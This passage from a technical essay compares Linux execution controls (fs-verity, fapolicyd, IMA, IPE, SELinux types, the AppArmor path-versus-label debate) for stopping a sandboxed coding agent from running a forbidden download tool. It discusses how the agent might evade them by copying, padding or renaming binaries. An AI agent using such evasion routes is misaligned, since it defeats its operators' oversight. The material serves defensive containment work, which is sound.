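fs-verity identifies a file by its file digest, which is a hash of the root hash together with the file's size and a few other settings. The root hash alone isn't enough, because a small file could consist of exactly the same bytes as the top block of a large file's tree, and the two would then have the same root hash. The file digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so an operator can't use one in a rule that expects the other.

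Once someone enables fs-verity for a file, nobody can write to it, even with write permission, so the agent can't pad it in place. People with the right permissions can still rename, link to or delete the file, and can change its owner and extended attributes. A copy has the same content but no hash tree, so fs-verity doesn't protect it. A rule that requires a particular fs-verity digest won't match the copy, although an ordinary SHA-256 rule would.

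The methods compare as follows:

| Hash | What it covers | When the system checks the content |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 of the whole file | Every byte | Before the program starts |
| Authenticode hash | The file without its checksum and signature area | Before the program starts |
| Windows page hashes | Each page separately | Page by page |
| CDHash | The code directory, which contains hashes of the program's pages | When macOS maps a page into memory |
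| fs-verity digest | Every byte, through the hash tree, plus the file's size | When the kernel reads a block from storage |

The fs-verity feature supplies a reliable digest and blocks reads of corrupted data, but it doesn't restrict which programs may run. To do that, other software has to compare the digest with a list or verify a signature on it.

### The trust database of fapolicyd

On Red Hat and Oracle Linux, administrators can use fapolicyd, a service that runs outside the kernel, to control which programs may run. According to Oracle's *About the Trust Database*, the service keeps a list of trusted files with the path, size and SHA-256 hash of each. It copies most entries from the records of RPM, the system's package format, and administrators can add other files by hand.

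Although the database contains hashes, fapolicyd doesn't compare them by default. Ubuntu's manual page for the configuration file describes four settings for this integrity check:

| Setting | What fapolicyd compares | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| none (default) | Neither size nor hash | It does not detect changed content |
| size | The file's size | It does not detect a replacement of the same size |
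| ima | The size, and a SHA-256 hash that the kernel stores in an extended attribute | Every file system that holds programs must support extended attributes |
| sha256 | The size, and a SHA-256 hash that fapolicyd computes | It slows the system down |

With the default setting, trust depends on the path. In a test in Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, an ordinary user copies the standard program ls to /tmp and tries to run it. The system refuses to run the copy, although it has the same content as the trusted original and a list based only on hashes would have allowed it.

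Red Hat also tests the sha256 setting. An administrator overwrites the program /bin/more with the content of another program, /bin/less, and an ordinary user then cannot start it. The fapolicyd service refuses the file, even though both programs came with the system, because the content at that path no longer matches the database. Elsewhere in the guide, Red Hat writes that fapolicyd stops trusting a file when its content changes, without mentioning that this depends on the integrity setting.

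In the running example, the package manager installed fetch, so fapolicyd trusts it. To block it, the operator has to add a deny rule ahead of the general rule that allows trusted programs. The deny rule can identify fetch by its path or its SHA-256 hash. It only has to recognise the original, because the default rules act as an allowlist. If the agent copies fetch to its project directory, with or without padding, the default rules refuse the copy because it is not in the trust database.

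The default setting is reasonable for directories such as /usr/bin, where the agent can't write. It is riskier for files that administrators add by hand. Oracle's example is a program in a user's home directory. An agent that runs under that user's account can normally change files there, and fapolicyd would still trust the path. The operator should either move such a program to a protected directory or turn on an integrity check.

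Oracle advises against the integrity check, however, because it increases the risk that the system will deadlock. Oracle doesn't explain how, but the way fapolicyd works suggests a reason. According to ManKier's *fapolicyd* manual page, the whole system depends on the service to approve access to essential libraries. If an administrator pauses fapolicyd with a debugging tool, other programs wait indefinitely for approval. Wrongly denying access could do almost as much harm. If an essential library no longer matches its database entry, fapolicyd may deny it to every program that needs it, including those required to repair the database.

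Red Hat documents the same check without advising against it and mentions only its effect on performance. An operator could reasonably follow either vendor. An isolated machine that runs only the agent is easy to restart or replace, so the risk of a deadlock may be acceptable there if the check detects changed files. There is more reason to follow Oracle's caution on a server that other people depend on.

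### IMA appraisal

Linux can also check content inside the kernel, with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Its appraisal feature compares a file's content with a reference value stored in the extended attribute security.ima. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, this value can be a hash or a digital signature. If the content doesn't match, the kernel refuses access with the message "Permission denied".

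Each file has its own reference value, so appraisal checks whether the file's content is still what someone approved, but not which program it contains. An unchanged fetch passes, and so does a copy of mv, the standard program for moving files, that someone has renamed rm, the name of the program for deleting them. IMA's developers give this example and explain that a file's name is stored in its directory, which appraisal doesn't cover.

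Appraisal can therefore make a path rule more reliable. An AppArmor rule that allows /usr/bin/git covers whatever file is at that path. If IMA also appraises the file, an altered file fails appraisal even though its path matches. The kernel can also keep a list of blocked hashes, which IMA's appraisal rules check by default. The list only matches exact hashes, so it doesn't cover copies of a blocked file with extra bytes added.

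How well appraisal detects changes depends on the reference value. If IMA uses a plain hash and the policy covers writing as well as reading, the kernel stores a new hash when the last program writing to the file closes it. This lets administrators edit configuration files without locking themselves out, but it also means a file padded in place on the running system can pass the next check. If the policy covers only reading, the old hash remains and the padded file fails.

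A signature is stricter because only someone with the private key can create one, and the IMA documentation recommends keeping that key on another machine. The kernel can verify the signature but can't create a new one after the file changes. Another policy rule can prevent programs from opening signed files for writing.

IMA appraises only the files its policy selects. According to the policy reference in the Linux kernel documentation (2008), the default appraisal policy covers files owned by root, the administrator account. Programs in /usr/bin normally belong to root, but a copy that the agent makes in its project directory belongs to the agent's account. To control such copies, an operator needs a policy that covers them or another rule that prevents them from running.

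### Integrity Policy Enforcement

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a Linux security module, like AppArmor and SELinux. The administrator's guide in Debian's copy of kernel 6.19 explains that IPE relies on file properties that nobody can change once they are set, rather than on paths or labels. One such property is the fs-verity digest. Another is that the file comes from a volume protected by dm-verity, which applies a hash tree to a whole read-only volume.

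An IPE policy is a text file with one rule per line. A rule can allow a file to run if it has a particular fs-verity digest or is on a signed dm-verity volume. IPE reads the rules from top to bottom and uses the first one that matches. If none matches, it uses a default that the administrator must state explicitly.

*Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains this requirement. IPE's developers wanted to control both the execution of programs and the reading of some important data files. Refusing unknown files works well for programs, but most programs also need to read ordinary files that nobody has verified. A built-in default would suit one operation and force administrators to work around it for the other.

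The operator could use IPE to give the agent a fixed set of tools. They would put git, Python and the test tools on a signed dm-verity volume, leave out fetch, and refuse all other programs by default. A copy of fetch from elsewhere wouldn't run, padded or not, because it wouldn't come from the signed volume.

IPE also protects the list itself. The kernel accepts a new policy only if it is signed with a key the kernel trusts, which makes it harder for an intruder with administrator rights to load a policy that allows everything. The kernel also will not replace a policy with an older version, although it does not keep the version number when the machine restarts. An administrator can still switch IPE to a mode that only logs violations, so the agent should not run with administrator rights.

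IPE's developers recommend it for devices with one clearly defined purpose, such as a network firewall, and say that using it on general-purpose computers is a long way off. Publishers usually sign software packages but not the individual files in them, so a normal package manager would install programs that IPE can't verify. A virtual machine built for an agent with a fixed set of tools is closer to a single-purpose device. But IPE would also refuse to run programs that a coding agent compiles and tries to test.

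### When the system computes the hash

A hash describes a file at the moment the system reads it. If the content changes after the check but before the program runs, the system may execute something it never approved. IMA's measurement feature, which records the hashes of files, logs an integrity violation if a program already has a file open for writing when the kernel starts to hash it, or opens it for writing after the kernel has finished.

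With fs-verity, neither case arises, because nobody can open a protected file for writing. The kernel also verifies data again when it reloads it from storage. IPE's developers also considered the danger of a storage device that delivers the correct content while the kernel computes the hash and different content when the program runs. IMA's hash of the whole file doesn't detect this, but dm-verity checks the blocks that the kernel actually loads.

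For an agent with an ordinary account, these gaps matter most in directories where it can write, because it can't change the programs in /usr/bin before or after the check. Regardless of when the file is checked, IMA doesn't detect changes to a program's memory after the kernel has loaded and checked it.

Computing a hash takes time, so most tools avoid repeating it. Santa caches its decision to allow a program and doesn't process later starts of the same one. By default, fapolicyd keeps information on up to 8,191 files and 1,549 processes. If it discards an entry, it must gather that information again, which slows the system. A stored result is safe only if the tool discards it whenever the file changes. With fs-verity, the file system builds a file's hash tree once, and the kernel can then supply the digest in the same short time regardless of file size.

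### Keeping the hashes current

Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* states that administrators must update hash rules by hand each time a file changes, even for a security update. It still rates hash rules as more secure than path rules for programs without a digital signature.

For App Control, Microsoft suggests limiting hash rules to the programs that need them. In its example, an organisation runs commercial software and one unsigned program that its staff wrote and rarely change. The administrator allows the commercial software by publisher, so most updates need no new rule. The administrator allows the internal program by hash and has to update the policy when the staff release a new version.

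Some tools can create many hash rules at once, but the rules still become outdated. Microsoft's Configuration Manager, which administrators use to manage large numbers of Windows computers, can scan a folder once and create rules for every program in it. If a file in the folder changes later, App Control blocks it until someone applies the policy again.

The fapolicyd service automates more of the work by following the package manager. When an administrator installs or updates software with the usual tool, DNF, a plugin notifies fapolicyd, which updates its database. If the administrator uses the lower-level rpm command, Red Hat says they must refresh the database themselves, or the system can freeze and need a restart.

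Some older packages contain only SHA-1 hashes, and fapolicyd never trusts their files when its integrity setting is sha256 or ima. The administrator has to add these files again with SHA-256 hashes. With the default setting, fapolicyd doesn't compare hashes, so the files cause no trouble.

Coding agents make a list of trusted hashes harder to maintain because they change software so often. They install packages with tools such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, and Oracle notes that administrators must add files installed this way to the trust database by hand. An agent may also compile a program, test it, correct a line and compile it again many times in an hour. Each build that differs by even one byte has a new hash that nobody could have listed beforehand. The operator can run the builds in a separate environment with looser rules, or use a tool that trusts a program because of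 the compiler or installer that produced it.

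## Identity by label: SELinux types

SELinux normally bases a new file's label on its directory, so when a coding agent keeps recompiling a program, all the builds can have the same label even though their hashes differ. To block fetch, the operator gives /usr/bin/fetch its own label and gives the agent no permission to run files with that label.

SELinux is the default Linux security module on Red Hat's systems. *The SELinux Notebook* (Haines, 2014) traces it to Flask, a project of the University of Utah and the US Department of Defense. The US National Security Agency developed it further and released it as open-source software.

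### Types, domains and rules

An SELinux label, or security context, consists of a user, a role, a type and, optionally, a security level. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* describes the type as the most important part, because the most common rules refer only to types. A process's type is called its domain. Red Hat's web server, for example, runs in the domain `httpd_t`, and its web pages have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. The extended attribute `security.selinux` holds a file's context, according to Red Hat's *SELinux Security Contexts*.

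SELinux controls access mainly through type enforcement: the kernel looks up the domain of the process and the type of the file in a policy, and the policy's rules determine what the process may do. Most rules have the same form:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;`

This rule names a domain, a type, a class and a permission. It lets processes in `httpd_t` read ordinary files of type `httpd_sys_content_t`. Directories, network sockets and processes are other classes, each with its own permissions. SELinux denies any permission that no rule grants, so the policy is an allowlist.

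The allowlist contains types, not individual files. If fetch and git have the same type, a rule of this form can't allow one and block the other. Many ordinary programs on Red Hat's systems share the general type `bin_t`, so the operator has to create a separate type for fetch before a rule can apply to it alone.

The kernel caches SELinux's decisions to save time. A cached decision concerns a domain, a type and a class, so, unlike a cached hash, it remains valid when a file's content changes.

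If ordinary file permissions forbid an action, the kernel doesn't consult the SELinux policy, and SELinux logs no refusal. An operator who reads only the SELinux log will therefore miss some of the agent's failed attempts.

Red Hat uses labels because a file can have several paths but has the same label through every path. The next section covers why AppArmor's designers objected to labels.

### The permissions for starting a program

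When a process duplicates itself, the duplicate has the same domain. *Computing Security Contexts*, a chapter from a later version of the notebook, explains that the domain can change when the process calls execve to start a program. This change is a domain transition. Four permissions govern what happens:

| Permission | Which domain needs it | For what | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execute` | The caller's | The program file's type | Running the file |
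| `execute_no_trans` | The caller's | The program file's type | Running the file without changing domain |
| `transition` | The caller's | The new domain | Changing to that domain |
| `entrypoint` | The new domain | The program file's type | Using the file to enter the domain |

A program needs the first two permissions in the table to stay in the caller's domain, and `execute`, `transition` and `entrypoint` to change domain.

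Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* gives the example of the passwd program, which has to access the file /etc/shadow to change a user's password. The program file has the type `passwd_exec_t`, and starting it moves the process into a domain with access to /etc/shadow. The `entrypoint` permission controls which programs can be used to enter the domain. Without this control, a user who was allowed to change to the domain could enter it with any program they could run, including one they had written.

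Withholding `execute_no_trans` can be just as useful. Smalley's change to Android's policy, *Remove execute_no_trans from unconfineddomain*, removed this permission from a domain that was otherwise largely unrestricted. After the change, if the kernel tried to start a helper program without a defined transition, the helper would fail to start instead of running with the kernel's own rights.

### A policy for the agent

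Suppose the operator runs the harness and its shell in a domain called `agent_t`, which has network access because the harness needs to reach the language model. Git, Python and the test tools have the type `tool_exec_t`, fetch has the type `fetch_exec_t`, and files in the agent's build directory have the type `build_t`. These rules control which programs the agent can start:

```
allow agent_t tool_exec_t:file { execute execute_no_trans };

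allow agent_t build_t:file { create write execute };
allow agent_t test_t:process transition;
allow test_t build_t:file entrypoint;
type_transition agent_t build_t:process test_t;
```

A complete policy would also need rules for reading files, using directories and connecting to the network. The last line makes `test_t` the default domain when a process in `agent_t` runs a file of type `build_t`, but it grants no permission. The operator gives `test_t` no network access.

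When the agent starts git, the executable has the type `tool_exec_t` and no transition rule applies. The process therefore stays in `agent_t`, and the policy grants the two permissions needed to run git without a transition.

When the agent tries to start fetch, the kernel reads the file's type, `fetch_exec_t`. No rule lets `agent_t` execute files of this type, so SELinux blocks the attempt. It also blocks test scripts from starting fetch, because `test_t` lacks that permission too.

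When the agent starts a program it has just compiled, the transition rule selects `test_t`. The policy grants `execute`, `transition` and `entrypoint`, so the program runs in `test_t`, without network access. It can't run in `agent_t`, because `agent_t` lacks `execute_no_trans` for files of type `build_t`. The operator doesn't need to know the program's name or hash in advance.

If the build directory contains a copy of fetch, the copy has the type `build_t` like everything else there, so it runs in `test_t` and can't download anything. SELinux restricts it as a file from the build directory, without identifying it as fetch. AppArmor can achieve a similar result with a child profile for everything in that directory.

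These rules cover only the programs the agent starts. If the agent runs a script by starting Python, the process stays in `agent_t` and has network access. A later section covers code that runs this way.

Some sandboxes set a flag called no_new_privs, which prevents a process from gaining rights by starting another program. *Computing Security Contexts* explains that SELinux then restricts domain transitions. Depending on the policy's settings, it either requires an additional permission or allows a transition only if the new domain's permissions are a subset of the old one's. The same applies to programs on a file system mounted with nosuid. If the transition isn't possible, the process would have to stay in `agent_t`, so under the policy above the compiled program wouldn't start. An operator who combines SELinux with another sandbox should test whether the transition still works.

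### How a file gets its label

A new file normally gets the type of its parent directory, but a policy can override this with another kind of transition rule. *Policy Language and the Example Policy Configuration*, an early SELinux document, explains that such a rule bases the new type on the domain of the creating process and the type of a related object, such as the parent directory. Two programs can therefore create files with different labels in the same directory.

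A file or directory's name can also affect which type it gets. Red Hat's *File Name Transition* describes rules that apply only to a new file or directory with a particular name. For example, a directory called .ssh gets a special type when an unconfined process creates it in the administrator's home directory. The rule compares only the last part of the path and requires an exact match. It takes effect when the process creates the object, so it doesn't correct the labels of existing ones.

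Some programs, such as the package manager rpm, choose labels themselves, subject to the policy. Before rpm creates a file, it gets the right label from the system. A later section covers labels written by installers.

In all these cases, the label depends on which process created the file and where, not on its contents, so identical files can have different labels and unrelated programs can share one.

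The system also keeps a list of default labels for paths. An administrator can compare a file's current label with this list and restore the default if the two differ. The operator in the example should list `fetch_exec_t` as the default for /usr/bin/fetch, because Red Hat warns that relabeling the file system undoes a label change made only on the file itself.

A label rule therefore depends partly on paths. AppArmor works out the path each time a program starts, while SELinux uses the stored label, which may come from the path the file had when someone last labelled it.

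### Moving, copying and editing

A file keeps its label when someone edits it, overwrites it or moves it within the same file system. A copy normally gets its label from its new directory or from a transition rule. Moving a file to another file system means creating a new file there and deleting the old one, so the new file's label depends on the program that moves it and on the policy.

Files can lose their labels when archived because, according to Red Hat, the standard archiving program tar doesn't keep extended attributes unless the user sets an option. In Red Hat's example, web pages extracted without this option would get the general type `default_t` instead of their original one.

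The following table applies these rules to the policy for the agent.

| Operation | Label of the file | What happens when the agent starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a link to fetch | `fetch_exec_t` | SELinux refuses |
| An administrator renames fetch in /usr/bin | `fetch_exec_t`, until someone restores the default labels | SELinux refuses until then |
| An administrator pads fetch in place | `fetch_exec_t` | SELinux refuses |
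| The package manager installs a new version of fetch | `fetch_exec_t`, if the list of default labels contains it | SELinux refuses |
| Someone puts a copy of fetch in the build directory | `build_t` | It runs in `test_t`, without network access |
| An administrator overwrites git with the content of fetch | `tool_exec_t` | It runs in `agent_t`, with network access |

Updates are easier to handle than with hashes because the new version of fetch gets the same label as the old one. The disadvantage, shown in the last row, is that the label still marks the file as an approved tool even though its content is now a different program. IMA appraisal with signatures could detect this change, so an operator can combine it with SELinux.

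### Who can change labels and labelled files

The policy fails if the agent can label one of its own files `tool_exec_t`. Tresys' *An Overview of Object Classes and Permissions* (2006) lists two permissions for changing a file's label: `relabelfrom`, which depends on the old type, and `relabelto`, which depends on the new one. The domain `agent_t` should have neither permission for types that matter to the policy, and it should be unable to choose those types when it creates a file.

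According to the Fedora Project, programs that set labels still need permission from the policy, and a confined domain might be able to use only a couple of contexts. Android's policy is stricter and lets only a named group of domains assign new labels to files.

Red Hat's *Unconfined Processes* shows that changing a program file's label can remove the program's SELinux confinement. In its example, an administrator changes the label of the web server's program file to `bin_t`, leaving the file's path and content the same, and restarts the server. The server then runs in an unconfined domain and can deliver a file that it couldn't read before because the file was intended for the file-sharing service Samba. When the administrator restores the original label and restarts the server, it is confined again.

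The agent also must not be able to write to files that already have the type `tool_exec_t`, because a file keeps its type when its content changes. It must not be able to create files in a directory of that type either, because new files normally inherit the directory's type. In the policy above, `agent_t` can write only to `build_t`, and files of that type can run only in the more restricted domain.

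A large policy may contain dozens of types for program files, and its author can easily overlook one. In Android's policy, some types that served as entry points to a domain were missing from `exec_type`, the group meant to contain them all. Smalley added them in *Make sure exec_type is assigned to all entrypoint types*, along with a `neverallow` rule that no type outside the group may be an entry point. The policy won't compile if another rule contradicts a `neverallow` rule, so the author finds the mistake before anyone uses the policy. The check happens only at compile time, and the rule doesn't refuse anything on a running system.

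### The agent's own domain

Most agents don't run in a domain like `agent_t`. Red Hat's default policy, the targeted policy, confines selected programs and leaves the rest largely unrestricted. According to Red Hat's *Targeted Policy*, the confined programs include almost every service that listens on a network, while logged-in users run in the domain `unconfined_t`. A harness started from a developer's terminal normally inherits this domain, as do the shell and commands it runs. A harness that runs as a background service isn't confined by default either, because system services without a policy of their own run in `unconfined_service_t`.

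SELinux still applies its rules to unconfined processes, but those rules allow almost everything, so ordinary file permissions are the main limit on what these processes can do. SELinux may therefore add almost no protection against an agent that runs unconfined, even when it is enforcing its policy.

An unconfined process can still enter a confined domain when it starts a program. The operator could define a transition from `unconfined_t` to a domain without network access for files of type `fetch_exec_t`. The installed fetch then couldn't download anything. A copy in the user's home directory would have the type for home files, so the transition wouldn't apply and the copy would run unconfined. An AppArmor profile attached only to fetch has the same weakness.

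Administrators can also assign people to confined SELinux users. Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*, which covers version 10 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, gives the defaults:

| Domain | Network access | Can become administrator through su or sudo | Can run files from the home directory and /tmp |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unconfined_t` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `staff_t` | Yes | With sudo only | Yes |
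| `user_t` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `guest_t` | No | No | Yes |

None of these domains blocks fetch by default. `guest_t` has no network access, so fetch can't download anything there, but a harness couldn't reach a language model over the network there either. In `user_t`, both would work.

The last column matters for copied and newly compiled programs. Red Hat's *Booleans for Users Executing Applications* describes settings that stop each type of confined user from running files in their home directory and /tmp. If an operator turns execution off for `user_t` and runs the agent in that domain, the agent can't run anything it saves in those places, including the test programs it needs. A policy with a separate test domain takes more work but lets the agent run its tests.

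The operator should check these settings on the machine itself, because the documentation can be wrong. In version 6, Red Hat didn't let guest users run files from their home directories by default. Its guide for version 7 said the same, but according to a bug report to Red Hat, version 7 did allow it by default.

SELinux's permissive mode, like AppArmor's complain mode, logs violations without blocking them. Administrators can make a single domain permissive while SELinux enforces the policy for the rest, so a system-wide status of "enforcing" doesn't prove that SELinux is enforcing the rules for `agent_t`.

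A new policy often blocks actions that the agent legitimately needs. Administrators can use a tool to turn logged denials into new rules, but Haines warns that this may open security holes and advises them to check which rules are required. With an agent, the log may also contain attempts that the operator meant to stop. If the operator converts the whole log into rules, the next attempt to start fetch could succeed.

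### Android's rule for newer apps

Android uses SELinux to stop newer apps from running programs stored in directories they can write to. Android Developers' *Behavior changes* says that untrusted apps that target Android 10 (API level 29) cannot call execve directly on files in their home directory. Each app declares the Android version it targets, and the rule also applies to apps that target later versions.

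The documentation calls the old practice a violation of W^X, the principle that a program shouldn't be able to both write to a place and execute code from it. Without this restriction, an attacker who exploits a flaw in an app could make it download and run a program. Apps should load only the binary code included in their APK, the package Android installs them from.

The restriction works through labels. OmniROM's *Enforce execve() restrictions for API > 28*, a policy change in the source code of an Android-based system, adds a `neverallow` rule that forbids the domains of untrusted apps from having `execute_no_trans` for the two types that label apps' data files. An attempt to run one of these files fails as long as the policy neither grants that permission nor defines a transition for the files.

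The rule excludes two domains that Android uses for apps written for older versions. Because their processes run in different domains, an older app can start a program from its data directory while a newer app on the same phone can't, even though the files have the same type.

The developers withdrew the rule when a compatibility test failed, as OmniROM's *Revert "Enforce execve() restrictions for API > 28"* records, and restored it in a later change that OmniROM also includes.

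The ban affected apps that came with separate programs or let users add them. Grote (2019) reported in *API 29* that the messaging app Briar would no longer be able to start Tor, which it uses for anonymous connections. Briar unpacked Tor into its writable data directory before running it. Grote expected that Briar could instead run Tor from the app's native library directory, which Android fills when it installs the app and which the app itself can't write to.

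That solution works only if the developer knows in advance which programs the app will need. In *Android behavior change*, Bik concluded that users of Chess for Android could no longer add chess engines from a memory card. Apps that targeted the previous version would still work, but Google Play had begun to require the newer target, so this helped only apps distributed outside Google Play. Bik proposed a special permission that users could grant to apps they trusted. In *Termux and Android 10*, a forum discussion, a participant pointed out that the ban was a problem for terminal apps, whose main purpose is to run programs.

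A coding agent, like a terminal app and unlike a messenger, needs to run files it has written. An operator could apply Android's rule and refuse to start any such file, including renamed, padded and newly compiled programs, but then the agent couldn't test the programs it compiles. Letting them run under tighter limits in a separate domain such as `test_t` suits coding better than a complete ban.

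### Wrong and missing labels

A wrong label can block legitimate work, as when a web server can't read a page that someone moved from a home directory. SELinux logs the server's domain, the file's type and the refused permission, so an administrator can find the cause.

A label that allows too much is harder to notice, because nothing fails. If someone restores the default labels before the operator has added fetch to the list, fetch gets the type `bin_t` again. An agent allowed to run `bin_t` programs can then run fetch, and SELinux logs no refusal.

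*selinux: split no transition execve check*, a kernel change proposed by Göttsche, describes a similar problem with programs that run with the rights of the file's owner, often the administrator. Such a program can get a general type such as `bin_t` if the policy has a mistake or a distribution's package moves the program to another path. SELinux then checks only whether the caller may run general programs without a transition. The program stays in the caller's domain, and SELinux checks its later requests to change user against that domain's permissions. The proposal would add a separate check for starting these programs, so that permission to run general programs wouldn't be enough.

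If a file system supports labels but a file has none, SELinux treats the file as having a default label for that file system. A file can lack a label because the system created it while SELinux was disabled. Red Hat strongly discourages disabling SELinux, partly because turning it back on is difficult.

Other file systems can't store a label for each file. *File System Security Contexts*, an older guide, gives the example of the CD-ROM format, where SELinux gives every file the same label. If fetch and git were both on such a disc, a type rule couldn't allow one and block the other. An administrator can choose the label when mounting the file system. Choosing a type that `agent_t` may read but not execute stops the agent from running any program on the disc, including those it needs.

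## The dispute between path-based and label-based control

In April 2006, Novell, which shipped AppArmor with SUSE Linux, submitted the code for inclusion in the standard Linux kernel. SELinux was then the only security module in the kernel, and some developers wanted to remove the module interface. After the submission, the debate shifted to whether a security system should identify files by path at all. LWN quoted Smalley, an SELinux developer at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his side did not feel threatened by alternatives but was "concerned about a technically unsound approach".

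The argument lasted about two years. James Morris and Karl MacMillan also argued for SELinux, while Johansen and Crispin Cowan, both at Novell, argued for AppArmor. David Wagner of Berkeley, who had helped build Janus, an earlier confinement system, took a position somewhere between the two sides.

### Several names for one file

LWN illustrated the main objection to path-based control with the password file, /etc/shadow. If an attacker can give this file a second name, an AppArmor rule about /etc/shadow doesn't cover the new name. An SELinux label applies to the file whichever name a program uses.

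Smalley took this objection to the kernel developers' annual meeting in July 2006, with a slide titled "pathname-based mechanism considered harmful". According to LWN's *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), he called anything that relies on paths inherently nondeterministic. The report doesn't include his reasoning, but he explained his view more fully in the 2007 discussion of Johansen's FAQ. He wrote that paths are ambiguous, change easily, and are often meaningless for temporary files. A rule can therefore treat the same file differently depending on which name a program uses and when.

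Cowan answered in a comment on *Kernel Summit 2006*. He agreed that extra names would be a problem in a system that listed the files a program may not open. AppArmor lists the files a program may open, so a second name for /etc/shadow helps an attacker only if the profile already allows that name. Somebody could create the second name in an allowed directory such as /tmp, but would need the privileges to do so.

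This answer is good for a narrow profile but weaker for a broad one, which allows more places where a second name would work. An LWN reader gave the example of a text editor, which people expect to open files all over the system. Developers at the summit suggested controlling who may create links, which AppArmor already did to some extent.

Joshua Brindle, another critic, disputed Cowan's claim that a path always leads to exactly one file. AppArmor's profile for a DNS server allowed access to the whole file system because the profile's author expected the server to confine itself to its own directory at startup. If that step failed, the profile let it access every file. AppArmor's developers handled this case by computing paths from the root of the namespace. The rules still depended on how the directory tree was arranged, and Smalley noted that AppArmor had to presume that someone trustworthy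 had set up the tree correctly.

David Lang, who defended AppArmor, reversed the /etc/shadow example. He argued that if somebody puts a different file at that name, SELinux still protects the old file, but every program that looks for /etc/shadow opens the new one. Another reader replied that the two cases aren't equally likely. An ordinary user could create a hard link to the password file from a writable directory on the same file system, but only someone who already had administrator rights could replace the file itself.

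### What a name is good for

Johansen's FAQ of April 2007 tried to give each approach a separate use. Labels suit secrecy because they attach the policy to the data. System integrity depends on programs finding the right file behind a known name, so paths, which attach the policy to the name, suit it.

Morris rejected this division. He wrote that SELinux's type enforcement came from work on integrity, and that a path is not a reliable guide to the security properties of the object it leads to. Links, configuration mistakes, damaged file systems or malware can all make a path lead to the wrong file. He also disputed that path-based control was the traditional Unix approach, since Unix stores a file's owner and permissions in its inode, which is already a form of labelling. He asked readers to imagine a Unix that instead kept all its permissions in a text file of path patterns.

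Morris later compared a path rule to a gate in the street in front of a house, which doesn't block the other ways to reach the doors and windows. Wagner (2007), in a reply on the kernel mailing list, thought such analogies were a poor guide. His example was a rule that lets a web browser use its settings directory but nothing else in the user's home directory. A stray link in the settings directory could defeat the rule in theory, but he had no such links and wasn't worried that one would appear by accident. He considered the rule good enough to be useful. He argued that anyone who wanted to keep all path-based modules out of the kernel had to show that the idea was obviously wrong and obviously useless.

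Cowan and MacMillan disagreed most directly over two files. Cowan cited /etc/resolv.conf, which lists the servers that translate internet names into addresses. Its content matters only because programs look for it at that name, so the name needs protection. MacMillan cited a private encryption key, which needs protection whatever its name is.

Both sides were right about their own example, and the programs an agent uses fall into the same two groups. Git resembles /etc/resolv.conf because scripts start it by name and the operator wants them to get the real git. Fetch resembles the private key because the operator objects to what its content can do, and a copy under another name can do the same. A path rule is therefore much better at ensuring that an approved tool is genuine than at keeping out an unwanted one.

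### Files that a confined program leaves behind

David Safford raised a different objection in the discussion of Johansen's FAQ. AppArmor confines a process but does not mark the files it writes with their origin. Other programs can use these files without restriction, even if a malicious process wrote them.

Cowan accepted the description but not the conclusion. AppArmor was designed on the assumption that an administrator who lets a program write to /etc/resolv.conf means to do so. Other programs' profiles determine whether they may read the file. Because each profile is independent, a reader can understand one by itself.

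Smalley replied that the profiles aren't independent, because a less trusted program can corrupt a more trusted one through a file that both use, even when each profile confines its program exactly as intended. He thought that protecting integrity required controlling how information flows between programs, and that this required labels that last as long as the data does. Wagner found this too sweeping and argued that it is often enough to restrict the untrusted program so severely that it has no open channel to the trusted one. Smalley said he would call that information flow control too, and doubted that AppArmor could provide it.

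Coding agents make Safford's objection more pressing, because they write files that other people and programs will use. If an agent writes a program under a strict AppArmor profile and a developer later starts that program from an ordinary terminal, it runs unconfined. An SELinux policy could limit files of type `build_t` no matter who starts them, but the default policy leaves the developer's terminal unconfined, so somebody would still have to write a suitable rule.

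The SELinux side also raised the problem of temporary files. Many editors save a document to a temporary file, which a rule about the original path doesn't cover, and then rename it over the original. MacMillan pointed out that a label can protect the content during this step, and also if the editor crashes and leaves the temporary file behind.

### Keeping labels correct

Safford argued that a system needn't choose between labels and paths. He observed that SELinux itself had to use paths to repair some files that programs had created with the wrong label, including /etc/resolv.conf. A background program called restorecond watched for these files and corrected their labels. He also cited IBM's RACF, a mainframe security product that keeps labels and paths for all files in one database.

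MacMillan called restorecond a hack but said it did not show a flaw in the model. He said the wrong labels came mostly from administrators' editors and scripts, which all ran in one unconfined domain, and that the proper remedy was to confine every program or change some programs to preserve labels. Andi Kleen, a kernel developer, objected that a great many programs might need changing, since almost any program can edit /etc/resolv.conf. Morris and MacMillan answered that the policy handles most labelling without any change to programs. Casey Schaufler, who was developing his own label-based module, still saw an advantage in paths, because a path policy has to mention only the relevant names, whereas a label system requires a label on every object.

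In June 2007 several developers suggested a compromise. Administrators would keep writing AppArmor's path rules, and a background program would translate them into labels. Cowan (2007) replied on the kernel mailing list that his team had favoured this idea the previous September and had built a prototype. The prototype failed when somebody renamed a directory, because every file under it, possibly millions, then needed a new label. He cited a report of a relabelling that ran for 30 minutes.

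His example was a website that a company has tested in one directory and wants to publish at a particular moment by moving it to another. AppArmor applies the rules for the new path at once. With translated labels, some pages would fail until the relabelling finished. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who supported the compromise, expected a delay of a second or two, while Cowan expected an hour or two for a large collection of source code.

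The experiment is evidence against using labels to imitate path rules, and Cowan claimed no more than that. He wrote that SELinux doesn't have the problem because access under SELinux isn't meant to change when a name changes.

### Cowan's summary of 2008

The argument returned in April 2008 with TOMOYO Linux, another path-based module. Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer, proposed enforcing a rule such as "no modifications to /etc/passwd" by looking up the inode behind the name and protecting that, so the rule would hold under every other name for the file. Tetsuo Handa of the TOMOYO project pointed out that if another rule allows changes to /tmp/passwd, and someone makes the same file available there, the system can't obey both rules. Wilcox called this a fundamental limitation of path-based security.

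Serge Hallyn of IBM then asked Cowan to repeat his account of what paths are good at. Cowan (2008), in his reply on the mailing list, began with a concession: a rule that forbids changes to a particular path "is broken", and AppArmor had no such rule for that reason. He went on to list five strengths of names:

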